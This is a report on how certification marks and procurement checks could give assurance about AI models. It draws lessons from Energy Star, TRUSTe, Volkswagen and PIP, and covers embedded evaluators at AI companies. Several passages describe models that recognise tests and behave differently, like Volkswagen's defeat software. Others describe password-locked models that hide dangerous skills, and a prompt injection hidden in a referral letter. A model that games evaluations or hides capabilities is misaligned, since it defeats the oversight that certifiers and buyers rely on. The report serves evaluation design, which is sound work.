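Four older schemes give some idea of what happens in practice.

| Scheme | What it covers | Role in purchasing |
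|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The security functions of one version of an IT product, such as a firewall | A condition of sale for US national security systems |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over its customers' data | Business customers ask for the report |
| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service | US agencies need it for the cloud services they use |
| Energy Star | The energy efficiency of an appliance or other product | US law tells federal agencies to prefer it |

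### Do buyers read the scope?

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the seller writes a document called the Security Target, which lists the functions the laboratory will check. The seller can leave out the product's most popular features. It can also assume that the customer's own systems will handle logins, in which case nobody tests them. Patel (2026) writes in *SoK* that buyers rarely open Security Targets, although they are public. The instructions for setting up the product as the laboratory tested it are often in a separate supplement, and administrators can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists.

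Patel used to evaluate products for a Common Criteria laboratory, so he has relevant experience, but he worked at only one and gives no figures. NCC Group's *Is a SOC 2 report enough to assess a third party* says that many organisations don't read past the first page of a SOC 2 report, but it gives no data either. The security specialist Zeltser points out that the seller sets the report's scope and picks the auditor, so buyers should ask which systems the seller left out.

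The evidence is firmer on what buyers do with security reports after the purchase. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, examined eight cloud systems at four federal agencies. The agencies had an official duty to read the providers' regular security reports, but they had fully carried out continuous monitoring, which includes reviewing those reports, for only three of the eight systems. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the reports for one of its systems, while the Department of Transportation did everything GAO looked for on both of its systems. The sample is too small to represent the whole government.

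### Does the certificate replace the buyer's own checks?

Whether a procurer can rely on a certificate depends on whether the certified property stays the same when the product reaches the buyer. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told US agencies to buy Energy Star or similarly efficient products unless the head of the agency found in writing that none was suitable or cost-effective. The rule is reasonable for refrigerators, which use about as much electricity in a government office as in a laboratory. Houde found that some households relied on the Energy Star seal when better information was available, but his data don't show whether purchasing officers do the same.

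The security of a cloud service depends heavily on how the customer sets it up. FedRAMP therefore tells agencies not to treat its certificates as a final judgment on security. Its four classes, A to D, show how much information a provider has agreed to supply, "not the level of security or protection provided". An agency still has to decide whether the service suits its own data and configuration and, if so, formally authorise its use.

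But rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June bar an agency from requiring extra information from a certified service unless a senior official finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies can still ask for clarification. The rule is meant to let the whole government reuse one certification, and it probably spares providers many duplicate requests. It also makes it harder for a single agency to investigate what the certificate doesn't cover.

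A buyer who only checks that a certificate exists can miss an explicit warning. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft cloud service called GCC High even though its reviewers lacked confidence in their ability to assess its security. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (2026), the authorisation came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies. A buyer who only saw GCC High in a list of authorised services would not see that notice.

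Official buyers are more cautious about SOC 2. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), SOC 2 is the outside framework that agencies use most often to approve pilots. FedRAMP decided to accept it only as a route to Class A, which is meant for low-risk trials, and acknowledged concerns about the quality of the audits. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* reports that accountants have similar worries about software companies that market the process as quick and simple.

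Private companies often send questionnaires as well. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmarking Report* cites Cyentia Institute research in which 84% of companies used questionnaires, some with more than 2,500 questions. Only 34% of the professionals who manage supplier risk found them useful. CBIZ sells SOC audits, so it has an interest in making questionnaires look bad. Still, a buyer who adds a questionnaire to a certificate gets more of the seller's own statements, not a test.

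### Do certified products fail less often?

The best evidence is on Common Criteria, which has traditionally graded products by Evaluation Assurance Level. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) explains that the level describes how a product was tested, not how secure it is. A higher level suggests better security only when the products being compared have the same security features.

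Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, matched 5,356 certificates to a public database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. They also compared each product's assurance level with the vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid. The correlation was −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.28 with their average severity. Products that had passed stricter evaluations had about as many known vulnerabilities as the others, but these tended to be less serious.

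This is mildly good news for the scheme. But the researchers had to leave out smartcards, a major category, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They also had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so the results can't show whether certification prevents failures. Companies that pay for a strict evaluation may already be more careful.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products were already public on the date of certification. Some of the matches will be wrong, and a few flaws may not have mattered in the certified configuration. Searching the same vulnerability database is still one of the easiest checks a buyer can make, and it takes a few minutes.

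The evidence for the other security schemes is thin. Almost half of the 24 agencies in a 2019 GAO review said that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but this was their opinion, not a count of breaches. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that FedRAMP authorisations had risen by 60% in four years, which measures how widely the scheme is used. Academic research on SOC audits has only recently begun, according to *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A procurer should not assume that either certificate predicts fewer failures.

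### How governments buy AI

US agencies now have to ask for documents when they buy a language model, but not for an independent audit. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires them to request four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
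- guidance for users
- a way to report bad outputs

The memo carries out an executive order on truthful and politically neutral answers, so it does little to help an agency judge whether a model can be misused for hacking. Agencies may request more, including the results and methods of bias tests and any changes a reseller has made to the model. Knowing about those changes is useful because agencies often buy from a company that didn't develop the model. The memo also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights.

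The strongest part of the memo is its advice that agencies make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. According to an OECD summary, an earlier memo, M-25-22, covers other contract terms, including limits on training public models with government data and protection against lock-in to one seller.

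AI companies can also get the older security certificates. In November 2026, Perplexity, an AI company, became the first to earn a Class C certificate through FedRAMP's new, faster process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). An agency can use that certificate when it considers where its data will go, but not as evidence that Perplexity's answers are accurate.

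Britain has focused on the supply of assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is mainly a plan to help the industry grow. It counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent assessors are a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap dates from the previous government, so its plans may change.

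Brundage and colleagues propose putting audit requirements into public tenders, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to require AI developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Few hospitals could afford even the lightest audit the paper describes, but 1,000 buyers sharing one would pay $300 to $600 each.

Common Criteria shows how a rule requiring certificates could go wrong. Patel describes consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate, because the customer only needs to see a certificate. A tender that asked only for "an independent AI audit" would encourage the same behaviour. Tenders should specify what the audit must cover and let small software firms reuse an audit of the model inside their products.

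### A hospital is offered a certified model

Suppose the note-writing assistant from the earlier hospital example listens to consultations and also drafts prescriptions, and the software firm that sells it has a certificate for its language model: "No dangerous doses in 3,000 medical questions, March 2026." The hospital asks for the test record and compares it with how it plans to use the assistant.

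| Question | In the test | At the hospital | Does the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version? | 4.1 | 4.3 | No, unless someone repeats the test |
| Which tools? | None | Reads patient records and drafts prescriptions | No |
| Which language? | English | English and Spanish | English only |
| Which users? | Testers typing clear questions | Doctors and patients interrupting each other | No |
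| Which safeguards? | Developer's filter on | Filter off, because it blocked some drug names | No |
| How much effort? | One attempt per question, marked by another model | About 500 consultations a day | Partly; ask how often the marker misses errors |
| What date? | March 2026 | December 2026 | Ask what has changed since |

The certificate is still useful, since a model that had failed the easy questions would not be worth a trial. The hospital can ask the firm to repeat the 3,000 questions with version 4.3 and the filter off, which should take little work because the questions already exist. The hospital should then test what is specific to its own use.

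The hospital could start with recordings of 300 consultations in English and 300 in Spanish, from many different doctors and with the patients' permission. Clinicians would then check every dose in the model's drafts. If they find no dangerous errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of drafts in each language contain one. At 500 consultations a day, that would still allow up to about five dangerous drafts a day.

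The doctors who sign the prescriptions should catch some of the five daily errors. The hospital can measure what share they catch by planting 50 wrong doses among the drafts in a rehearsal without real patients. If the doctors catch 40, or 80%, one error a day would remain. Fifty is a small sample, so the true share could be as low as about 68%, which would leave 1.6 a day. The hospital should compare this with the errors doctors make without the assistant, since that is the alternative to using it.

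Testers should also try to make the assistant issue a prescription without a signature, for example by hiding an instruction in a referral letter. The hospital has neither the staff nor the facilities to test whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so it should leave those tests to specialists.

The results then belong in the contract. GAO looks for a measure of performance, a method of measuring it and a way to enforce it, and found all three for only five of the eight cloud systems it examined. The hospital's contract could set a maximum rate of dose errors, have clinicians check a random sample every month, and let the hospital suspend payment if the rate exceeds the maximum. The contract should also require the firm to give notice before it changes the model, the tools or the filter.

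### Buyers who want a yes or no

A purchasing committee might reasonably object that it wanted a certificate to avoid doing all this. It must either buy the assistant or not. Patel describes how most buyers see only the word "certified" and none of what the Common Criteria evaluator learned, including which functions were tested thoroughly and which were tested lightly. A certifier that offers a detailed record may lose business to one that offers a simple pass.

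Unlike a shopper, a procurer can refuse to sign until the seller hands over the test record. The seller may have good reason to withhold some of it, such as the model's answers about dangerous viruses, but it can still supply the model version, settings, number of attempts and failure counts. Even if only a few large buyers insist, the certifier has to keep a proper record, and smaller buyers can then ask for it too.

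Getting the record is easier than reviewing it. GAO's findings suggest that organisations can receive security reports and still not review them, and a small hospital may have nobody who can. One team could instead read the record for a group of hospitals, run the tests on consultations and give each committee the short answer it wants. That answer would cover a specific use rather than the model in general, such as "Approved for outpatient notes in English, version 4.3, with a doctor signing every prescription."

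## Guarding against false assurance

A reviewer can tell from the test record that a certificate covers the wrong version of a product, but not that the test misses half of all dangerous products or that the worst sellers were the most eager to apply. Older certification marks have failed in both of these latter ways, and the figures from those failures are useful to anyone designing a mark for AI models.

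### How much a mark tells a buyer

Suppose 100 models apply for a mark. Twenty are unsafe, which here means that a determined user could get them to do something dangerous. The test passes 95% of the safe models and, because of the elicitation gap, 50% of the unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a marked model is unsafe:

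(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 12%

The mark goes to 76 safe models and 10 unsafe ones. Choosing a marked model cuts the buyer's risk of getting an unsafe one from 20% to 12%, which is useful but far from "safe".

| Unsafe models that pass the test | Marked models that are unsafe, if 5% of applicants are | If 20% are | If 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 7% |
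| 25% | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 3% | 12% | 26% |
| 80% | 4% | 17% | 36% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% | 40% |

In the bottom row, unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, so buyers learn nothing from the mark. The columns, which show different shares of unsafe models, matter as much as the rows, and nobody knows what share of frontier models is unsafe in this sense. A certifier therefore can't honestly print "97% of marked models are safe", however good its test is.

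A larger elicitation gap does more damage than the rows show, because it also moves models from "safe" to "unsafe". Suppose somebody publishes a better scaffold a year later, and 10 of the 76 marked models that seemed safe turn out to be dangerous with it. The label still reads the same, but 20 of the 86 marked models are now unsafe. That is 23%, more than the 20% that buyers thought they faced without any mark, even though the certifier made no arithmetic mistake.

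### Worse sellers seek the mark: TRUSTe

The calculation assumes that every model applies. If developers of unsafe models are more than 1.9 times as likely to apply as developers of safe ones (95 ÷ 50), marked models will be more dangerous than the average model. This effect, which economists call adverse selection, is plausible whenever well-known sellers can rely on their reputations and lesser-known ones need a mark to reassure buyers.

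TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

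Edelman found that, among roughly half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference persisted when he allowed for traffic, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. One certified company offered "free" gifts in exchange for sign-ups, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week.

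TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman's measure is also open to question, since TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site sent or ban spyware from its downloads, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users read the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he is right, the seal misled them whether or not TRUSTe applied its own rules properly.

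The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were in January 2006. He had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor visited them, so the trend is only suggestive. He argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and buyers were slow to notice when later members didn't deserve it. A mark for AI models that launches with three famous laboratories could become less reliable in the same way.

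A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among 287. It evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But three sites are too few to prove much, and among more complex sites Edelman's estimate was less favourable for BBBOnLine than for TRUSTe, though it was not statistically significant. Detailed evaluation was slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog, and its website reported only 631 certificates when Edelman was writing. BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants after he had drafted the article.

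The US Federal Trade Commission later charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly re-checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled in November 2014 and agreed to pay $200,000, about what 25 customers paid in a year at the top fee Edelman lists.

### The certifier does not check: Energy Star in 2010

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. It used them to submit 20 invented products to Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 were approved, 2 were rejected and 3 had received no answer when the investigation ended.

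The approved products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that an automated system handled such applications and sent them to a human reviewer only if the figures looked unusual. The clock's efficiency figures were plausible, so probably nobody read the description. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It did query a dehumidifier that was 20% more efficient than any on its list, but then accepted an email from the fake manufacturer confirming the number.

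Only 4 of the 20 products needed confirmation from an outside body. Energy Star rejected two of these, a fan and a light bulb, after finding that the designated bodies had not approved them. It approved the third, an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached, although GAO had left the safety file number blank. It never answered about the fourth. Of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation, it approved 14 and rejected none.

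These numbers are small, but they show the difference between requiring an independent test and checking that it happened, which certifiers tend to combine. The requirement is useful only if somebody asks the laboratory whether it did the test. GAO did not examine Energy Star's checks on products already in shops, so the experiment can't show how many real appliances had false ratings.

Evaluators of AI models are tempted to accept a developer's test results without checking them when the results arrive in a tidy file. A certifier can't repeat every test, but it can pick a few results at random and reproduce them from the raw records.

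### The product recognises the test: Volkswagen

Energy Star could have caught the petrol alarm clock by reading the form, but Volkswagen's diesel cars passed real tests in properly run laboratories. Their software detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

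Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, yet both passed in a California laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit in the same road tests, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

The emissions certificate belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table, because the software let a dirty Volkswagen pass as reliably as a clean car. More laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. The researchers succeeded by measuring the same quantity in a setting the software didn't treat as a test and comparing the two results. A language model may also recognise a test, so a certifier can similarly compare its failure rate in the test with its failure rate in a sample of real work.

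### The mark covers less than people think: PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE mark, which makers need to sell medical devices in the European Union. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

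The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed the implants' design documents and PIP's quality control system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never had an implant tested and never examined the business records, which could have revealed the purchases of industrial silicone. PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the evidence before each visit. Courts have disagreed about how much blame the certifier should bear.

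TÜV Rheinland had approved a description of the implant and a set of procedures for making it, but a patient who saw the mark could reasonably have believed that somebody had tested implants like hers. PIP followed neither the description nor the procedures, and a certifier that relies on documents and announced visits will rarely catch a company that lies consistently.

Most current AI marks are also based on documents. The PIP case is a reason to print on them, in large type, "We reviewed the developer's documents and did not test the model."

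### Do people take more risks with a marked product?

A misleading mark does more harm if it also makes people less careful. Economists have debated for decades whether physical safety measures have this effect. In 1984, Kip Viscusi found no fall in aspirin poisonings that he could attribute to child-resistant caps, and suggested that parents had become careless about storing medicines. But Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that such caps had reduced young children's deaths from prescription drugs by up to 45%. People may become less careful, but apparently not always enough to cancel the benefit.

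Caps physically stop children, whereas a mark only gives information, so these studies apply only partly to marks. There is less evidence on marks themselves. In the experiment on identifying bacterial infestations with AI, certification lowered participants' vigilance only slightly. GAO's evidence is closer to real behaviour, because real companies asked to buy from two of its fake manufacturers after seeing them listed as Energy Star partners. But this doesn't prove that the companies would have skipped their own checks before paying.

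We can still work out how much of their own checking users can skip because of a mark before they are worse off. In the main example, an unmarked model has a 20% chance of being unsafe and a marked one 12%, a reduction of about 42%. Suppose a hospital would normally run its own trial but skips it for a marked model. The hospital is worse off with the mark if the trial would have caught more than 42% of unsafe models, and better off if it would have caught only 10%. A hospital's trial is probably better than the certifier's test at finding wrong doses and much worse at finding hacking skills, so the hospital should keep the trial but limit it to what the hospital can judge.

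### Remedies and their record

From 2011, a maker could use the Energy Star seal only after an approved laboratory had tested the product and an independent certification body had reviewed the results. The certification bodies also had to re-test a sample of products every year. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* presents this as a response to GAO's embarrassing report, although GAO notes that plans for independent testing already existed in December 2009. The best evidence for the reform is still the 2010 experiment, in which only outside confirmation stopped any of the products. Repeating the experiment under the new rules would be a fairer test of them.

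Unannounced checks are meant to catch products that change after approval or differ from the sample supplied. After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit makers of medical devices without notice at least once every three years, and EU law later required such visits at least once every five years. One visit in five years would do little to deter a determined fraudster. A certifier can check an AI product far more often by opening an ordinary customer account and running some of its test questions through it. This would reveal a version swap or a relaxed filter, but not what the model can do without safeguards. The developer might also recognise the certifier's traffic, so the certifier should vary its accounts and questions.

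Published failures let outsiders judge the certifier. According to Edelman, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required any member to change anything. One report he cites counted two withdrawn certificates in ten years. He suggests that regulators could require certifiers to publish complaints, much as the US government publishes complaints about airlines.

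A rejection rate alone doesn't show whether a certifier is rejecting the unsafe models. In the Bayes example, the certifier rejects 14% of applicants, close to the 12% that TRUSTe reported. But a certifier that rejected 14% at random would have the same rate, and its mark would be worthless. Readers need to know what share of unsafe models pass. To measure this, an outside body could adapt GAO's method by submitting models with a deliberately hidden dangerous skill, like the password-locked ones researchers have already built, and counting how many get the mark.

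Suppose a certifier tests 20 models with planted unsafe skills and passes 5 of them. It then misses about 25% of unsafe models, so if 20% of applicants are unsafe, about 6% of the models that get the mark are unsafe. Because only 20 planted models were tested, the 95% interval for that 6% is wide, from about 2% to 11%. Planted skills may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Even so, no current AI mark seems to come with an estimate this informative.

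### Who pays the certifier

A certifier earns a fee when it approves an applicant and risks losing a customer when it refuses. Edelman thinks this explains much of TRUSTe's leniency. The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements.

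Auditors under the ordinary system reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers introduced the random assignment, the pooled fee and the re-measurement together, so they can't say how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. A certifier who wants the same result should probably copy all three changes.

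Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial ties, and they propose waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A levy on developers could fund a pool like Gujarat's. But few organisations can test a frontier model well, so there would be few auditors to assign at random. The pool would also need managers whom the developers don't appoint, which is a problem for any body run by the large AI companies.

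Defenders of the usual arrangement can point to electrical safety marks. Manufacturers have paid for them for more than a century, and few people worry that a certified kettle will electrocute them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks producer payment always corrupts a mark. But several other things keep electrical certifiers honest:

- Any competent laboratory can repeat the test and get nearly the same number.
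- A kettle that gives its owner a shock is visibly at fault, and investigators can trace it to a maker and a certifier.
- Inspectors make unannounced visits to factories, often several times a year.
- A large certifier has thousands of customers, so it can afford to lose one.

Fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, the forerunner of UL Solutions, in its early years. They also had a reason to want its testing to be reliable, because they lost money whenever a bad product burned down a building.

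TRUSTe was paid by the websites it certified, but it lacked most of these protections. Someone who received 485 emails a week could hardly tell which website was responsible. AI certification currently looks more like TRUSTe in this respect. A second laboratory may get a different result by trying harder, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. A certifier of frontier models would also have perhaps half a dozen possible customers, so losing one could cost it a sixth of its income. Producer payment might work for narrow claims that others can easily retest, such as how often a product gives a wrong dose on a published set of questions, but it is a poor choice for claims about dangerous capabilities.

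### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies announced arrangements that avoid some of these problems by bringing outside researchers into their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It also said that, to count as independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people.

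A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these assessments differ. The main source for METR's terms at Anthropic is Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's redaction terms appear in a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

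| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can ask to remove | Material in narrow preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
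| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether the removal was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and compared the scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the scheme's independence, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

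OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its agreement with Transluce bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a worrying finding about such a model would reach a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

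Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics noticed that the assessors got less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

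*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but there is less reason to wait before publishing a finding about the company's conduct.

Both schemes look more financially independent than ordinary certification. Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire is harder to call independent because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

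But an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. Transluce hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, though the details are still open. In the meantime, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back. Transluce's promise to publish which requests OpenAI refused is a good partial remedy, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to punish an evaluator by quietly denying access.

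Redaction rights have already limited what an outside evaluator could publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much wider power than the preset categories it had described in October, though the assessment may have had separate terms.

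METR disclosed all this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is far more than a buyer learns from most certificates. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have disagreed. Neither company's scheme awards a mark, but a developer could easily use one to advertise a model as "independently assessed by METR". An honest advertisement would need to add a sentence such as "The developer withheld most of the key evidence from the published report."

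## Setting expiry, re-testing and withdrawal

A developer that adds that sentence has an honest advertisement, but it may stay honest for only a few months. A certificate can be accurate when the certifier signs it and become wrong later, even though nobody lied or made a mistake.

### How a true label becomes false

The most obvious cause is an update to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that capability can jump without a new release. A label that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have seemed to cover both versions.

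New tools can have the same effect. A hospital assistant that can only draft emails has never sent a patient's records to a stranger. Once the hospital lets it send emails, that history is no longer reassuring.

Sometimes people find a better way to use a model that hasn't changed. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had models attack a corporate network without supporting software. The firm then gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, another name for a scaffold, and that model matched the leader. Booz Allen (2026) concluded that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarm, but its conclusion fits what other researchers have found about scaffolds.

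Computing also gets cheaper. If the price of tokens halves, a criminal who could afford 40 million tokens per attempt can afford 80 million. In the invented example of 100 hacking tasks, doubling the tokens per attempt let the model complete about four more tasks.

### Comparative and absolute claims

Comparative claims become outdated when other models improve. Claude Mythos was first in the ranking Booz Allen published on 2 September. By 28 October, Booz Allen had added 12 models, four of which were in the top ten, and Claude Opus 5 was first. A warning that Mythos was "the best hacker of any model tested" would have been out of date within eight weeks, even though Mythos was no less dangerous.

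The opposite claim, that a model is worse at hacking than the leading model, is more likely to stay true as the leading model improves, but it also becomes less reassuring. Naming the other model and the date partly solves this, since "scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in October 2026" will stay true.

Absolute claims, such as "completes hacking tasks of up to 8 hours", don't depend on competitors, but they become outdated when someone gets better performance from the same weights. Booz Allen's harness shows that a certifier can't assume a better scaffold will help two models equally and so leave a comparison between them intact.

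### Eight months of test networks

AISI's results from 2026 give an idea of the pace.

| Reported | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | The newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | The newer checkpoint was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts |
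| 1 December | Zero Energy: AISI's hardest, with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, left open whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI began building harder networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

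The cost fell too. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168 and took 15.4.

The December result is limited because the developer's cyber safeguards were off, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The table also mostly compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one model's label would have become false this quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so a label recording that failure would still be accurate. But a general statement that AI models can't break into well-secured networks would have stayed true for less than eight months. A certifier that renewed its labels with the April test would also have learned little, because the test had become too easy for the best models.

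The pace of progress is also hard to forecast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Over three years, the first rate would multiply task length by about 23 and the second by about 200. Nobody should rely on either figure that far ahead, but a three-year certificate has to remain accurate however fast capabilities actually grow.

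### A three-year certificate

Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the company's AI safety certificate is valid for three years. UL schedules annual surveillance, priced separately, to confirm that the customer has adequate processes for keeping the product within the requirements. The customer must report every change to the product, and UL decides whether the change needs a new assessment. An unreported change makes the certificate invalid. The customer must also keep a record of complaints and tell UL promptly about substantial hazards to users.

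This arrangement is predictable and probably fairly cheap. A buyer can write the end date into a contract, and the maker of a stable product, such as a cooling system controller, will have few changes to report. A chatbot that changes every week would require about 156 reports in three years, and UL would have to either read them all carefully or approve most of them with little review.

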